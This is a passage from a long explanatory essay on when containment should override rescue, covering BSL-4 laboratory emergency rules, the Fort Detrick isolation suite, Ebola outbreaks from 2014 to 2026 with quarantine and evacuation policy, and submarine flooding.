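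Staff and city responders alike need security clearance, medical clearance and training in the mock laboratory to enter the suite, so ambulance crews stay outside. Under the plan, "there are no exceptions" unless the university has shut the facility down, put the viruses away and decontaminated the area. The people inside must get the casualty through decontamination and "deliver a clean patient to responders outside the lab", where city paramedics take over.

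Boston University leaves the details of decontamination to the laboratory's operating procedures. Other laboratories' rules suggest that staff would usually shorten the chemical shower rather than skip it. At one government laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland, people leaving because of a fire or a minor cut still go through the shower. If the automatic cycle doesn't start, they pull a handle that douses the suit and scrub for about a minute. American guidance on BSL-4 laboratories normally requires everyone to leave through the changing and shower rooms, but it makes an exception for emergencies. A laboratory would therefore be allowed, but not required, to skip the shower for someone who is dying.

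Afterward, the rescuers decontaminate their own suits in the usual way. The emergency team works out who was exposed and what was contaminated, and the university notifies Boston's health commission.

The shower can delay defibrillation by several minutes, because a defibrillator's pads must touch bare skin and removing the casualty's suit inside the laboratory could expose the casualty to the virus. The inequality from the first section shows when a shorter shower is justified. Suppose each minute of delay lowers the casualty's chance of survival by 5 percentage points. Cutting the shower from eight minutes to one then saves 0.35 lives on average. Suppose also that virus left on the suit could infect all five people waiting outside and kill 90% of them, or 4.5 people on average. The shorter shower saves lives on average if it raises the chance of infecting them by less than 0.35 ÷ 4.5, or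 about 8 percentage points.

A minute of scrubbing with strong disinfectant probably leaves a risk well below the limit. This limit is far higher than the one for a dying astronaut in Houston, mainly because doctors can isolate five exposed people before they infect anyone else.

### Whether life or containment comes first

The main American manual, the CDC's *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, is advisory, so much depends on what each institution writes for itself. It states that no single document can identify every combination of risks, and so asks laboratories to assess their own. A passage quoted in Texas A&M University-Commerce's *Biosafety Laboratory Manual Requirements* calls for each laboratory to have emergency protocols, including for "exposures, medical emergencies, facility malfunctions". The World Health Organization's *Laboratory Biosafety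 Manual* also lists emergency response among its core requirements.

A US Army rule for biological defense laboratories (*Emergencies*, Code of Federal Regulations) put people first more clearly. After an accident, staff were to "assist persons involved", remove contaminated clothing, decontaminate the area, and if necessary "remove personnel from exposure to further injury". Warning people in neighboring rooms was second on the list. The one condition was that rescuers wear appropriate protection.

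Boston University's stated aim in an evacuation is to "get out safely and as fast as possible, while maintaining biosafety and biosecurity". People in the suite "cannot simply leave". They may first have to return animals to their cages or kill them, and lock up or neutralize samples. This is reasonable if they have ten minutes to spare, but the aim doesn't settle what they should do if they have only one minute.

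It may also be unclear who decides. In CDC's *Operations* (2024), a recorded training session about biological laboratories in general, Yale's biosafety officer, Benjamin Fontes, explained that once someone calls 911, the local fire department is in command and the university supports it. In Boston, the university and the city would set up a joint command. A fire chief who found a worker trapped would have considerable authority and a strong urge to send a crew in, but the crew would lack the clearances the university's rule requires.

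Firefighters may not have been vaccinated against the organisms in the room, so Fontes advised laboratories to discuss beforehand whether they would grant an "emergency waiver", in effect a rescue exemption, to let them in with extra protective equipment.

### Fire and power failure

Fire is a harder case than a collapse because it can disable everyone in the suite. Smoke detectors in the Boston building alert the fire department automatically, and staff evacuate the affected floor and the floors above and below it. According to Boston University, trainers tell firefighters that they can't break the building's shatter-resistant windows and that the building is too tall for a ladder truck.

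If smoke overcame everyone in the suite, the entry rule, read literally, would keep firefighters out until someone had decontaminated the suite. Cleared colleagues would have to attempt the rescue, and they would first need to put on suits. This is the closest the Boston rules come to leaving people inside. They don't forbid a rescue, but they could delay one until it was too late. The restriction could also protect firefighters, not just the public, since a firefighter with no training in a BSL-4 suite might become another casualty. Under the Army's more permissive rule, staff were to call the fire department at once and advise the firefighters to bring their own air supply.

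Designers have mostly removed the conflict in a power failure by storing what people need to leave properly. Without these reserves, losing power could be just as dangerous, because the suits need air and the rooms need fans. The Boston laboratory has four separate electrical feeds and two generators. If the air compressors fail, a reserve tank holds enough air for everyone in suits to get out, and the laboratory stores enough disinfectant for a full exit even if the city's water fails. If every source of power failed, work and ventilation would stop. The rooms would no longer draw air inward, but the fans wouldn't push air out either.

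In Michael Crichton's 1969 novel *The Andromeda Strain*, scientists study a lethal organism from space in an underground laboratory built over a nuclear bomb. If the organism breaks out of containment, a countdown to detonation starts automatically. Only one man has a key that can stop it, and the planners chose him because they believed unmarried men make the best decisions of this kind. The bomb is a much stronger precommitment than anything in Boston, because nobody has to bring themselves to set it off. But the planners misunderstood the hazard. The scientists realize that the organism would feed on the explosion's energy, and the man with the key has to race to stop the countdown.

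Real laboratories can take the simpler option of destroying the viruses and sparing the staff. For example, Boston University may neutralize its stocks of dangerous agents before a catastrophic hurricane.

### The Slammer

The US Army's plans for its Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases at Fort Detrick, which opened in 1969, included a small hospital for people who might have been infected at work. *Managing Potential Laboratory Exposure to Ebola Virus* (Kortepeter, Martin and colleagues, 2008) describes a suite of 1,288 square feet with two patient rooms, a treatment room and equipment for intensive care. The suite was effectively a second BSL-4 laboratory for housing patients, with its own ventilation and low air pressure. Caregivers could wear the same air-fed suits as the scientists and leave through a chemical shower. Supplies went in and out through a sterilizer, a box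 lit by ultraviolet light, or a tank of disinfectant. The suite was nicknamed "the Slammer" because of its airtight doors.

The institute lists 21 people admitted between October 1972 and February 2004, 18 of them its own investigators. None developed the disease or produced antibodies indicating infection. Together they spent 336 days in isolation, an average of 16 each. The longest stay was 42 days, for someone who had cut a finger while working with Machupo virus, which causes a hemorrhagic fever.

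The suite was used less than the list suggests. Five of the 21 people had improvised or more conventional arrangements, in one case because the suite was closed for maintenance. Four had worked with viruses that would probably not lead to admission today. The institute admitted 14 of the 21 after possible exposure to BSL-4 viruses and isolated them in the suite. Something had pierced the skin of eight of them, and the other six might have breathed the virus in. Eight of the 14 received plasma from people who had recovered from the disease.

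Nobody fell ill, so the Slammer's airtight doors never had to contain a contagious patient. Its record is good evidence that laboratory accidents rarely led to infection, but weak evidence that the suite would have stopped an outbreak.

### The Ebola exposure of 2004

The last person on the list was a virologist working with mice that had been infected two days earlier with a mouse-adapted strain of Ebola. Nobody knew how dangerous this strain was to humans, but the natural virus kills up to 90% of the people it infects. The virologist was injecting several mice with antibodies, using the same syringe for each. The fifth mouse kicked the syringe, and the needle went through the gloves on the virologist's left hand and made a small cut.

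The scientist immediately squeezed the cut to make it bleed, but cleaned it only after going through the chemical shower, rinsing it with a liter of sterile water and scrubbing it with iodine for ten minutes. In this case containment did come before treatment, if only by a few minutes. The delay was partly to protect the scientist, since taking the suit off in the laboratory would have risked a second exposure.

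The institute considered sending the scientist to an ordinary hospital, or home with regular checks, as it had after some less serious accidents. It chose the Slammer because needles transmit Ebola efficiently. The scientist agreed to go in, but the choice was not entirely free, because state or local health officials could have forced a quarantine if the scientist had refused.

Accepting isolation meant three weeks behind airtight doors, with daily blood tests and no approved treatment for Ebola if a test came back positive. Outside experts agreed that no safe plasma from survivors was readily available, and that there was little evidence it would help. The institute got emergency clearance for two experimental drugs, to be considered only if the scientist showed signs of infection. One had improved survival in a small number of infected monkeys, but neither had been shown to work in people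 with Ebola.

Caregivers wore gowns, gloves, masks and eye protection from the start, and planned to change into air-fed suits if the scientist developed symptoms. They took these early precautions partly because nobody knew when a person with this strain would become contagious. They also wanted to avoid giving the scientist a cold, because a fever from it might have led to unnecessary procedures or a longer stay.

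None of the five mice turned out to have detectable virus in its blood at the time of the accident. The scientist went home after 21 days and never became ill.

Three months later, a similar accident killed Antonina Presnyakova, a researcher at Russia's Vector institute in Siberia. She pricked her hand with a contaminated needle while working with infected guinea pigs. Doctors treated her in an isolation ward, but she died two weeks after the accident. The scientist at Fort Detrick could not have known at first whether the earlier accident would also be fatal.

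### A second barrier, and when it fails

In both cases, doctors could take the person out of the laboratory without releasing a possible infection into the town. A laboratory can open its door onto another contained space, whereas the officer in the flooding ship has only one door, and opening it lets the water through. If the isolation ward has a 1% chance of failing, moving an infected worker there carries a hundredth of the risk of sending the same worker home. Under Apollo's medical exemption, by contrast, the patient would go to an ordinary hospital.

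The patient may still get worse care, because a small isolation suite lacks the specialist doctors, scanners and blood supplies of a large medical center. The institute at Fort Detrick tried to make up for this by borrowing staff from nearby hospitals and keeping ventilators and other equipment on standby. Kortepeter and colleagues concede that it is easier to put an isolation unit inside or beside a major hospital, as Emory University and the University of Nebraska have done.

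Kortepeter and colleagues also acknowledge that the Slammer may have been stricter than necessary. The CDC advised that ordinary hospitals could safely treat patients with viral hemorrhagic fevers if staff took the right precautions. They reply that most experience with Ebola and related viruses comes from hot, humid parts of Africa, and that such viruses might survive longer in the cool, dry, recycled air of an American hospital. The worry is reasonable, but they offer no case in which this happened.

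A second barrier can run out of space. In 1977 and again in 1978, a leaking or dropped vial exposed two people at once, the most the Slammer could hold. An explosion that injured six would have forced the institute to choose who got a room or to send some of the injured to less prepared hospitals. When casualties outnumber rooms, a laboratory may therefore again have to choose between insiders and the public.

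The problem can also return with a virus that spreads before it causes symptoms. People who may have been exposed but are not ill are usually advised to check their temperature twice a day, which works only if fever comes before they are contagious. If the virus spreads earlier, doctors would have to isolate everyone who might have been exposed, including people who had lunch with a lab worker after an accident that nobody noticed.

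Even a slower virus can get past the second barrier if nobody knows the barrier is needed. Kortepeter and colleagues describe a scientist infected with Sabia virus, another cause of hemorrhagic fever, who did not report the possible exposure and was ill for five days before seeing a doctor. A clinic warned the emergency department about the possible case, but staff took no special precautions for 12 hours. Investigators eventually identified 142 people who might have had contact with the virus, including 61 workers in the hospital's laboratory, and surveillance lasted six weeks. Nobody else caught the disease, probably more because the virus spreads poorly between people than because of the hospital's precautions.

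Kortepeter and colleagues advise laboratories to ask about accidents without punishing anyone, because punishment could discourage reporting. The same concern applies to how people are treated inside the second barrier. A scientist who pricks a finger has some reason to report it if they expect good care and a release date, but a strong reason to hide it and go home if they expect to be sealed in and abandoned.

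## Ebola isolation

The scientist whom the Army isolated at Fort Detrick in 2004 had an intensive-care room and a staff of specialists. In August 2014, as Ebola spread through Monrovia, the capital of Liberia, the city ran out of isolation beds. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) had to send sick people home while it was building its largest-ever treatment center, according to *Distribution of household disinfection kits during the 2014-2015 Ebola virus outbreak*.

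The epidemic lasted until 2016 and killed more than 11,000 people, nearly all in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone. It raised the question of abandonment in three forms. Hospitals in rich countries debated whether to withhold treatments that endangered their staff. Liberia's government sealed off a neighborhood. And foreign health workers who caught the disease flew out, while most of their African colleagues had to stay.

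### Why nursing a patient is dangerous

Ebola spreads through direct contact with the blood, vomit, diarrhea or other body fluids of someone who is ill with it or has died of it. Symptoms can take up to 21 days to appear, and people are generally not contagious before they do. The amount of virus in the body rises as the illness gets worse, so patients are most contagious when they most need nursing, and their bodies remain contagious after death. Ebola therefore tends to kill relatives, nurses and the people who wash the dead, rather than strangers.

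In 2014 doctors had no proven drug for Ebola. They could replace the fluids and salts a patient was losing, which meant inserting needles and cleaning up after someone who might be vomiting for days. *Ethical considerations in the management of Ebola virus disease* (Solano, Gilbert and colleagues, 2015) points out that nurses are the most exposed because they spend the longest with patients. Treatments that spray droplets into the air, such as some kinds of mechanical ventilation, add to the danger.

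Ebola had killed 495 health workers by the end of March 2015. Of the 830 who had caught it by early that year, well over half died. Symons's *Healthcare workers and the duty to treat Ebola patients* reports that health workers in the West African epidemic were 21 to 32 times more likely than the general public to become infected. Liberia had 51 doctors for 4.3 million people when the epidemic began, so each health worker's death also harmed patients with other illnesses. Routine care nearly stopped in parts of the region, and many people died of conditions unrelated to Ebola.

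### The dispute over resuscitation

In September 2014 Thomas Eric Duncan, a visitor from Liberia, fell ill with Ebola in Dallas. The hospital put him on a ventilator and a dialysis machine, but he died. Two of his nurses caught the virus and recovered. That October, officials at three American hospital systems told Reuters they were considering whether to withhold some procedures from Ebola patients or to leave the choice to individual doctors.

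The argument for a blanket rule against cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) was partly medical. CPR rarely saves a patient whose organs are already failing, and it works less well with every minute of delay, which an Ebola team can't avoid because it has to put on protective clothing first. A nurse who sees a patient's heart stop may also be tempted to rush in without full protective clothing, and a rule made in advance guards against that. Solano and colleagues accepted much of this reasoning. They thought CPR inappropriate for Ebola patients and warned that a patient with a massive hemorrhage could pose an enormous risk to staff.

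The argument against a blanket rule was that patients differ, and we can use the inequality from the first section to see how much. Suppose five people take part in a resuscitation, each has a 1% chance of catching Ebola from it, and half of those infected die. The attempt then causes an average of 0.025 deaths among the rescuers, so it is worth making if it raises the patient's chance of survival by more than 2.5 percentage points. It probably won't raise it that much for someone with multiple organ failure whose rescuers need five minutes to dress, but it very likely will for a previously healthy patient whose heart fails while a nurse in full protective clothing is standing by with a defibrillator.

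A blanket rule against resuscitating Ebola patients would also have singled out one diagnosis. The 2010 American Heart Association guidelines, quoted in *A critical review of the factors leading to cardiopulmonary resuscitation*, called for trying to resuscitate every hospital patient in cardiac arrest unless the patient had a valid order against it or showed signs of irreversible death.

The blanket rule also relied on pessimistic estimates of survival. Many people quoted a death rate of 60% to 90%, but Solano and colleagues cite MSF figures of 25% and 37% from two places in Guinea, and only five of the first 24 patients treated in high-income countries died. The Guinean groups were small, and the patients in rich countries had far better care than most. Still, a hospital that assumed a 90% death rate when it wrote its rule would have given up on people it could probably have saved.

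The debate did not produce a single policy. Solano and colleagues recommended that hospitals agree on a process in advance, so that the decision would be based on a clear institutional policy or an expert group's advice rather than left to one doctor at the bedside. Some specialist units gave Ebola patients dialysis, and nobody reported that staff had caught the virus by doing so.

The Australian protocols of the time also set less conspicuous limits. Patients had to stay in the isolation unit until fully recovered, which ruled out most scans and major surgery. Laboratories often ran only the few tests that staff could do near the bed, and patients who needed blood often got it without the usual matching. Solano and colleagues objected to the limits on testing, arguing that laboratory staff have the same duty to patients as doctors and nurses. A ban on moving a patient to a scanner can lead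 to the patient's death, as a ban on chest compressions can, but it is easier to keep because nobody has to watch a heart stop while obeying it. Jonsen made the same observation about life-and-death choices hidden in general policy.

### Whether health workers must go in

All of this assumes that someone is willing to enter the room. Participants in the ethical debate after the 2003 SARS epidemic broadly agreed that health workers have a duty to treat infectious patients, but that the duty is limited by how great the risk is, how well staff can protect themselves, and whether they have the right skills.

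People in Guinea who had lived through the epidemic took a similar view. Symons describes a survey of 220 health workers and 252 members of the public there, in which 47% said that the duty to care was not absolute and depended on matters such as working conditions and family responsibilities. Another 23% said that health workers had no such duty, so at most 30% thought it was unconditional.

Few health workers elsewhere have ruled out treating Ebola patients. In *Readiness To Manage Ebola Virus Disease Among Emergency Healthcare Workers in Uganda*, 87% of staff said they were uncomfortable near a patient with suspected or confirmed Ebola, but only 14% said they would never care for someone with Ebola symptoms. In an older American survey of 1,000 doctors, 80% were willing to treat patients with an unknown, lethal illness, though only about 20% felt prepared to.

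Volunteering to travel to an epidemic is a bigger step. *A Survey of UK Healthcare Workers' Attitudes on Volunteering to Help* (Turtle, McGill and colleagues, 2015) received 3,109 replies. Of those who answered, 58% had not considered going to West Africa, and another 15% were considering it but had not yet volunteered.

People may not act as they say they would in surveys. Solano and colleagues judge from experience with Ebola and SARS that staff rarely refuse when they have adequate information, training, equipment and working hours. If that is right, the duty to treat works in practice as a bargain in which the employer also has obligations, including getting staff out if something goes wrong.

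### When a carer collapses

The University of North Carolina's *Special Pathogens Response Center (SPARC) SOP* (2025) includes a procedure for when a staff member wearing protective clothing falls ill or loses consciousness in the room of a patient with Ebola or a similar disease. The clothing is hot and heavy, so even a healthy nurse could faint in it.

If the nurse can still walk, a colleague who monitors the protective clothing talks the nurse through walking to the door and taking that clothing off. Two more people put on protective clothing to help. If one of them has to enter the room, that person also takes over the patient's care, so that neither the nurse nor the patient is left alone.

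If the nurse has collapsed and a colleague is in the room, the colleague drags the nurse to the doorway by the armpits or the ankles, whichever are closer to the door. Two rescuers in clean protective clothing meet them there. If the nurse was the only staff member in the room, two rescuers put on protective clothing and one goes in to drag the nurse to the doorway.

If the nurse has no pulse, one rescuer starts chest compressions at once in the patient's room while the other begins cutting off the contaminated gown and suit. They slide the nurse onto a bedsheet and drag it to the undressing area. There they finish cutting the clothing along the chest, arms and legs, ease the hood off, and tuck the cut clothing under the nurse's sides. They can then attach defibrillator pads and, as needed, the nurse is taken to the emergency department on a stretcher.

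The procedure has no clause for leaving anyone behind. But rescuers from outside must first put on protective gear, as at Boston University, so a nurse working alone could wait several minutes for help.

Giving compressions to a nurse but not to an Ebola patient is consistent, because compressions are much more likely to succeed on the nurse and less dangerous to the rescuers. The nurse was healthy enough to work that morning and probably isn't infected, so the virus is on the suit rather than in the blood. Stronger feelings for a colleague than for a stranger may also have influenced the procedure, but the differences in risk and chance of success are enough to produce the same result.

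### The sealing of West Point

In August 2014 the government opened a holding center for suspected Ebola patients in a school in West Point, a crowded settlement of about 70,000 people on a peninsula in Monrovia. Many residents objected, partly because the center took patients from other parts of the city. On August 16 a crowd broke in and carried off mattresses and equipment, and 17 patients left.

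On the evening of August 19, President Ellen Johnson Sirleaf announced a quarantine of West Point and a nationwide night curfew. By the next morning, soldiers and police were blocking the roads and a coast guard boat was patrolling offshore. Later that day, security forces went in to bring out the district's government commissioner and her family. A crowd threw stones, and soldiers opened fire. Shakie Kamara, a 15-year-old boy, was shot in the legs and died.

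Many people in West Point earned their living day by day in other parts of the city, which they could no longer reach. Food prices inside roughly doubled. The government and aid agencies brought in rice and water, and people waited in long lines for them. Some residents got out by bribing the guards.

On August 29 the government announced that it would lift the quarantine, and it did so the next morning, after ten days. That was less than half of Ebola's maximum incubation period, so officials could not have been sure that everyone infected before the cordon had shown symptoms. The reason they gave was that residents were now working with the health teams. That cooperation may have been a real change, but hunger and anger were foreseeable on August 19. Sirleaf later conceded that the cordon had been a mistake. If she was right, the government was correcting a bad plan, so West Point is weak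 evidence that people lose the nerve to carry out sound containment rules.

The evidence that the cordon slowed the epidemic is weak. *Evidence for Declining Numbers of Ebola Cases* (Nyenswah, Westercamp and colleagues, 2014) tracked Montserrado County, which includes Monrovia, and found that cases were falling by October. But they had kept rising for some weeks after the cordon ended. West Point held about 5% of the county's 1.5 million people, and by the time cases fell, Monrovia also had more treatment beds and safer burials. Because of the bribery, even the ten days of the cordon were not a reliable test of its effect.

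A cordon also differs from a watertight door because most of the people behind it are healthy, and shutting them in with the sick can kill them. If the cordon raised each resident's chance of catching Ebola by a tenth of a percentage point, and half of those infected died, it would kill 35 people in West Point. To be worthwhile, it would have to save more than 35 people outside, even without counting the boy the soldiers shot or anyone who went hungry.

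The argument from equal risk doesn't support the government's case either. Nobody in West Point had agreed to the rule beforehand, and residents could see that it did not apply equally, because security forces had escorted an official and their family out.

On August 1, 2014, authorities had set up another cordon, a 20,000-square-kilometer quarantine zone around the main center of the epidemic, and soldiers strictly enforced it, according to *Acceptability of community quarantine in contexts of communicable disease epidemics*. Guinea also quarantined more than 54,500 people who might have been exposed.

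Officials in one Liberian county tried a different approach that September in Mawah, a village of about 800 people. Nyenswah, Blackley and colleagues (2015), in *Community Quarantine to Interrupt Ebola Virus Transmission*, report that villagers had already quarantined a household themselves, but the outbreak grew. The district's Ebola task force then spent time explaining the disease to village leaders and seeking their cooperation before it quarantined the whole village, whereas in West Point the government started with soldiers. This approach is easier in a village where everybody knows the leaders than in a city district, and the task force had no similar village to compare Mawah with.

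### Who was flown out

In late July 2014, two Americans at a mission hospital in Monrovia fell ill with Ebola. Kent Brantly was a doctor with the charity Samaritan's Purse, and Nancy Writebol was a missionary with the Christian organization SIM. Their organizations arranged flights with the help of the State Department, and in early August a jet fitted with an isolation tent took them one at a time to Emory University Hospital in Atlanta. Both recovered.

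Sheikh Umar Khan, a virologist who had treated more than 100 Ebola patients in Kenema, Sierra Leone, fell ill the same month and went to an MSF center in his own country. A course of ZMapp, an experimental mixture of antibodies, was available, but his doctors decided not to use it, partly because they feared the public reaction if he died after receiving an untested drug. There was talk of flying him abroad, but it didn't happen, and he died on July 29. Brantly and Writebol received ZMapp within days of his death.

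In September, Sierra Leone asked the World Health Organization (WHO) to evacuate another of its doctors, Olivet Buck, to a hospital in Hamburg. WHO declined, and she died too.

Martin Salia, a surgeon from Sierra Leone, did get a flight that November. He was a permanent resident of the United States, and his wife in Maryland agreed to repay the government for it. An early test had wrongly come back negative, and he was very ill when he reached Nebraska, where he died two days later.

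These decisions depended mostly on a patient's citizenship or residence, employer and access to money, and less on the danger to the receiving country, which appears to have been low. *COVID-19 in comparison with other emerging viral diseases* counts 11 Ebola patients in the United States in 2014, seven of them medically evacuated. Only two people caught the disease there, and both had nursed Duncan, who had arrived as an ordinary passenger and gone to an ordinary hospital. No staff were infected in the specialist units that took the evacuees. Seven patients are too few to show that the risk was close to zero, but they suggest that admitting a known Ebola patient to a prepared hospital was safer than discovering one in an unprepared hospital.

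Of the seven evacuees, only Salia died. Good hospitals must account for some of this low death rate, but selection does too, because the sickest patients often could not survive the journey or died before anyone arranged it.

The United States could not fly out every African nurse who caught Ebola, so in November 2014 it opened a hospital in Liberia, the Monrovia Medical Unit, with 25 beds reserved for health workers of any nationality. The military built it, and officers of the US Public Health Service staffed it. It was meant to assure doctors and nurses of good care if they fell ill, so that they would keep working and others would come.

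Some ethicists object to giving health workers better care than their patients, arguing that people will come forward for isolation only if everyone gets the same treatment. Others reply that a nurse who recovers, or who never quits, goes on to treat many others. Both arguments can be true. It is hard to know how much the health workers' unit in Liberia helped recruit staff, because the epidemic there was already shrinking when it opened.

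### Why a promise of rescue can strengthen containment

Someone with a fever during an Ebola outbreak can report it or say nothing, much like the laboratory worker with a pricked finger. If enough people hide because they expect isolation to go badly, a strict policy can lead to more infections than a lenient one.

Suppose isolation is perfectly secure under a harsh policy, but 40% of infected people hide, and each of them infects three others. The average infected person then causes 1.2 new infections, and the outbreak grows. Under a more generous policy, staff move patients to better hospitals, and each patient who comes forward causes 0.1 new infections during the move. But only 10% of infected people hide, each still infecting three others. The average falls to 0.39 new infections (0.3 from those who hide plus 0.09 from those who don't), and the outbreak dies out.

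More generally, a promise of rescue reduces infections if

(a − b) × R > (1 − b) × r

In this formula, a is the share of infected people who hide when they expect abandonment, b is the share who hide when they expect rescue, R is the number of people each hidden patient infects, and r is the number each rescued patient infects. With the invented figures above, the harsh policy would do as well as rescue only if moving a patient caused at least one new infection on average. The evacuations of 2014 caused far fewer infections per patient than that.

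Several studies suggest that people avoid isolation when they expect it to go badly. In *Homecare for sick family members while waiting for medical help*, people in Sierra Leone who had nursed relatives at home said they feared separation and doubted that the health system could help. Even when treatment beds were available, some families kept the sick at home and buried their dead in secret.

Health workers can react in the same way. Ghana had no Ebola cases in 2014, but it told staff with possible early symptoms to stay home, monitor themselves, and report if they did not improve. *Health workers perceptions and attitude about Ghana's preparedness* found that some workers took this to mean they might be neglected if they caught Ebola from a patient.

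But fear of abandonment is only one reason people stay away. Some of the families in Sierra Leone did not at first think the illness was Ebola, some lacked money, and some felt they had to care for a relative themselves. A promise of rescue would do little to persuade a family that thinks its child has malaria. The promise also has to be believable, and in August 2014 MSF could not have kept it in Monrovia because it had no free beds.

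A government that has the beds to treat infected doctors may still break its promise to bring them home. Before an outbreak, it has good reason to make that promise because it wants doctors to volunteer. By the time a doctor is infected abroad, they have already helped, and closing the border may be more popular than keeping the promise. If doctors foresee this, fewer will volunteer. The problem is the same as in Kydland and Prescott's flood plain example, except that here the government is tempted to withhold a rescue it promised.

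### Vaccines and antibody treatments

Better medicine made isolation less like abandonment. In a trial in Guinea in 2015, researchers vaccinated the contacts of Ebola patients and the contacts of those contacts. Among those vaccinated immediately, no one fell ill with Ebola ten or more days after vaccination. In the next large outbreak, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo from 2018 to 2020, health workers vaccinated more than 236,000 people, according to KFF's *Comparing U.S. Ebola Outbreak Response Capabilities and Practices Over Time* (2026).

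Doctors also compared four treatments during that outbreak. About half of the patients given ZMapp died, compared with about a third of those given either of two newer antibody treatments. Among patients who arrived with little virus in their blood, the newer antibodies cut deaths to around one in ten.

Both advances change the inequality. A vaccinated nurse faces much less danger at the bedside, so p falls. A patient who comes in early has much more to gain, so s rises, and the patient also has a selfish reason to enter isolation before becoming very contagious. The dispute over resuscitation also becomes less pressing, because fewer patients need it and staff are better protected.

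Drugs did not remove the need for trust, because they could not help people who sought treatment late or not at all. The 2018 to 2020 outbreak, in a region at war, took 22 months to end, and 66% of people with reported cases died, twice the death rate in the trial of the newer antibodies.

Two smaller outbreaks in 2025 also show that containment depends on more than vaccines. In Congo's Kasai province, health workers ended an outbreak of the Zaire species, which the vaccine and antibodies target, in about three months, but 45 of the 64 people infected died. Uganda faced the Sudan species, which had no licensed vaccine, and contained it in a similar time with only 14 cases. The first known patient there was a nurse who had visited several health facilities and a traditional healer before he died. Uganda began a trial of a candidate vaccine within days, but fast contact tracing probably accounts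 for much of the success.

### The outbreak of 2026

The Bundibugyo species caused the outbreak that Congo declared in May 2026, and doctors again had no licensed vaccine or treatment for it. Trials of candidates began only in July. WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reports 12,550 confirmed cases and 6,209 deaths in Congo by December 2. Health workers are again among the dead. This is the second-largest and fastest-growing Ebola outbreak on record, according to the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention in Xinhua's *Ebola outbreak tops 12,500 cases as response sees mixed progress* (2026).

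In 2014, as the physician Céline Gounder recalls, the United States brought infected American health workers home. In this outbreak, the White House decided in 2026 that no exposed American would come home for treatment, according to a Reuters investigation by Abutaleb, Lewis and colleagues (2026), *How Trump's America First policy hit the Ebola response in Congo*. At least three of the country's 13 specialist units had already agreed to take two American doctors, Patrick LaRochelle and Peter Stafford. LaRochelle had been flown home after an exposure in 2018 and expected to be flown home again.

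Instead LaRochelle went to Prague, where he turned out not to be infected, and Stafford went to Berlin, where he recovered. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the government "cannot and will not allow any cases of Ebola" into the country, as The Intercept's *Trump Administration Tries to Shift Blame for Ebola Response* (2026) reported. Doctors, nurses and former health officials wrote to Congress to object. In July the government also barred anyone, including US citizens, who had been in Congo within the previous 21 days from flying to the United States.

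This is the closest thing to a test of whether a promise of rescue keeps health workers volunteering. Nineteen people told Reuters that the threat of treatment abroad and the 21-day rule had dramatically slowed the flow of American medical volunteers. At the Congo treatment centers run by Samaritan's Purse, Brantly's former employer, the share of staff who were American fell from 80% to about 20%.

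The evidence fits the argument, but it doesn't separate the fear of abandonment from other reasons for staying home. Franklin Graham, who runs Samaritan's Purse, said that the quarantine policy had more than doubled the cost of sending a medical worker. Someone who can give up one month but not two might stay home without fearing abandonment. Neither LaRochelle nor Stafford was left without care, and both praised the hospitals that took them. It is also hard to say how much the loss of volunteers worsened an outbreak that had no vaccine and was already spreading through a war zone. The US health department replied that keeping the disease out and fighting it at its source are both essential.

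The administration's substitute was a 50-bed quarantine camp on an air base at Laikipia, Kenya. A Kenyan court suspended construction on May 28, but work went on. Musambi (2026) reported in *Ebola quarantine center for Americans is up and working in Kenya* that seven American staff of Samaritan's Purse were spending 21 days in military tents in Kenya in July. Ynet's (2026) Hebrew version of the Reuters investigation said that the camp cost about $70 million and was empty in October.

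People who lived near the base feared that the camp would bring Ebola to Kenya, which had no cases at the time, and two people died when protests turned violent. On November 26 the High Court ruled that the government had violated the constitution by not consulting the public (King, 2026, *US Ebola quarantine facility ordered to halt work amid deadly outbreak*). Residents of West Point had made a similar complaint about the holding center in their school. Kenya's health secretary, Aden Duale, had asked in June where the country would treat its own people if every county refused to host an isolation center. Any promise to rescue patients requires a place to put them, and the people who live there bear some of the risk.

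In Congo, most infected people are still outside the isolation system. WHO said in late November that more than 80% of new cases were people health workers had not listed as contacts of a known patient. Some communities believe that Ebola is fake or that poison or witchcraft causes it, and armed groups have attacked clinics. *Ebola outbreak update as of December 1* (Herriman, 2026) lists 40 deaths in that day's official report. Twenty-five of those people died in the community rather than in a treatment center, so they may have spent their most contagious days among the people caring for them.

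## Submarine damage control

Lloyd Maness, an electrician's mate on the American submarine *Squalus*, was in much the same position as the officer at the watertight door in the first section. In May 1939 he held a door open for several shipmates while water poured through it, then shut it with other men still on the far side. He had seconds to change his mind, while the officials who cordoned off West Point had ten days.

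Damage control, a ship's procedures for limiting flooding and fire, includes closing off compartments. Crews seem to follow these rules more reliably than people followed quarantine rules in Houston or Monrovia. That impression is partly misleading, because a crew that fails to close the door in time may leave no survivors to report it.

### How fast a ship floods

Steel walls called bulkheads divide a hull into compartments, with watertight doors and hatches between them. If the crew shuts them, water from a hole floods one compartment instead of spreading to others. Navies have lost ships because people escaping from damaged compartments left doors and hatches open behind them.

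Pumps are no substitute for a closed door. Water enters through a hole at a rate of about

Q = A × √(2 × g × h)

where Q is the flow, A is the area of the hole, g is the acceleration due to gravity, and h is the depth of the hole below the surface. Through a hole of one square foot, 15 feet down, water enters at about 31 feet per second, or 13,900 gallons a minute. All the fixed pumps on a large warship can together remove only about 12,200 gallons a minute, and the crew can't use all of them on one compartment. The crew therefore has to confine the water first and pump it out afterward.

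The flow grows with the square root of depth. The *Squalus* came to rest at 240 feet, which is 16 times as deep, so the same hole would let in four times as much water, about 56,000 gallons or nearly 240 tons a minute. Even with a large warship's pumps, a crew at that depth could keep up only with a hole smaller than a quarter of a square foot. The actual limit would be lower, because the pumps would have to push water out against the pressure of the sea. Ragged edges and trapped air slow the flow through a real hole, but not by enough to make pumping a good first response.

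Flooding is worse in a submerged submarine than in a surface ship. A submerged submarine weighs about as much as the water it displaces, so any water that gets in drags it down, and the deeper it goes, the faster the water enters. The crew can regain some lift by blowing water out of the ballast tanks with compressed air, but they can't gain any more this way once the tanks are empty.

Depth also makes the decision to close a door hard to reverse. At 240 feet, seawater presses on each square foot of a bulkhead with a force of about 15,000 pounds. If the door opens toward the flooded side, nobody can push it open against that force. The officer in the first section might relent after ten minutes of knocking and open the door, but a submariner who relented would be unable to open such a door.

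### The loss of the *Squalus*

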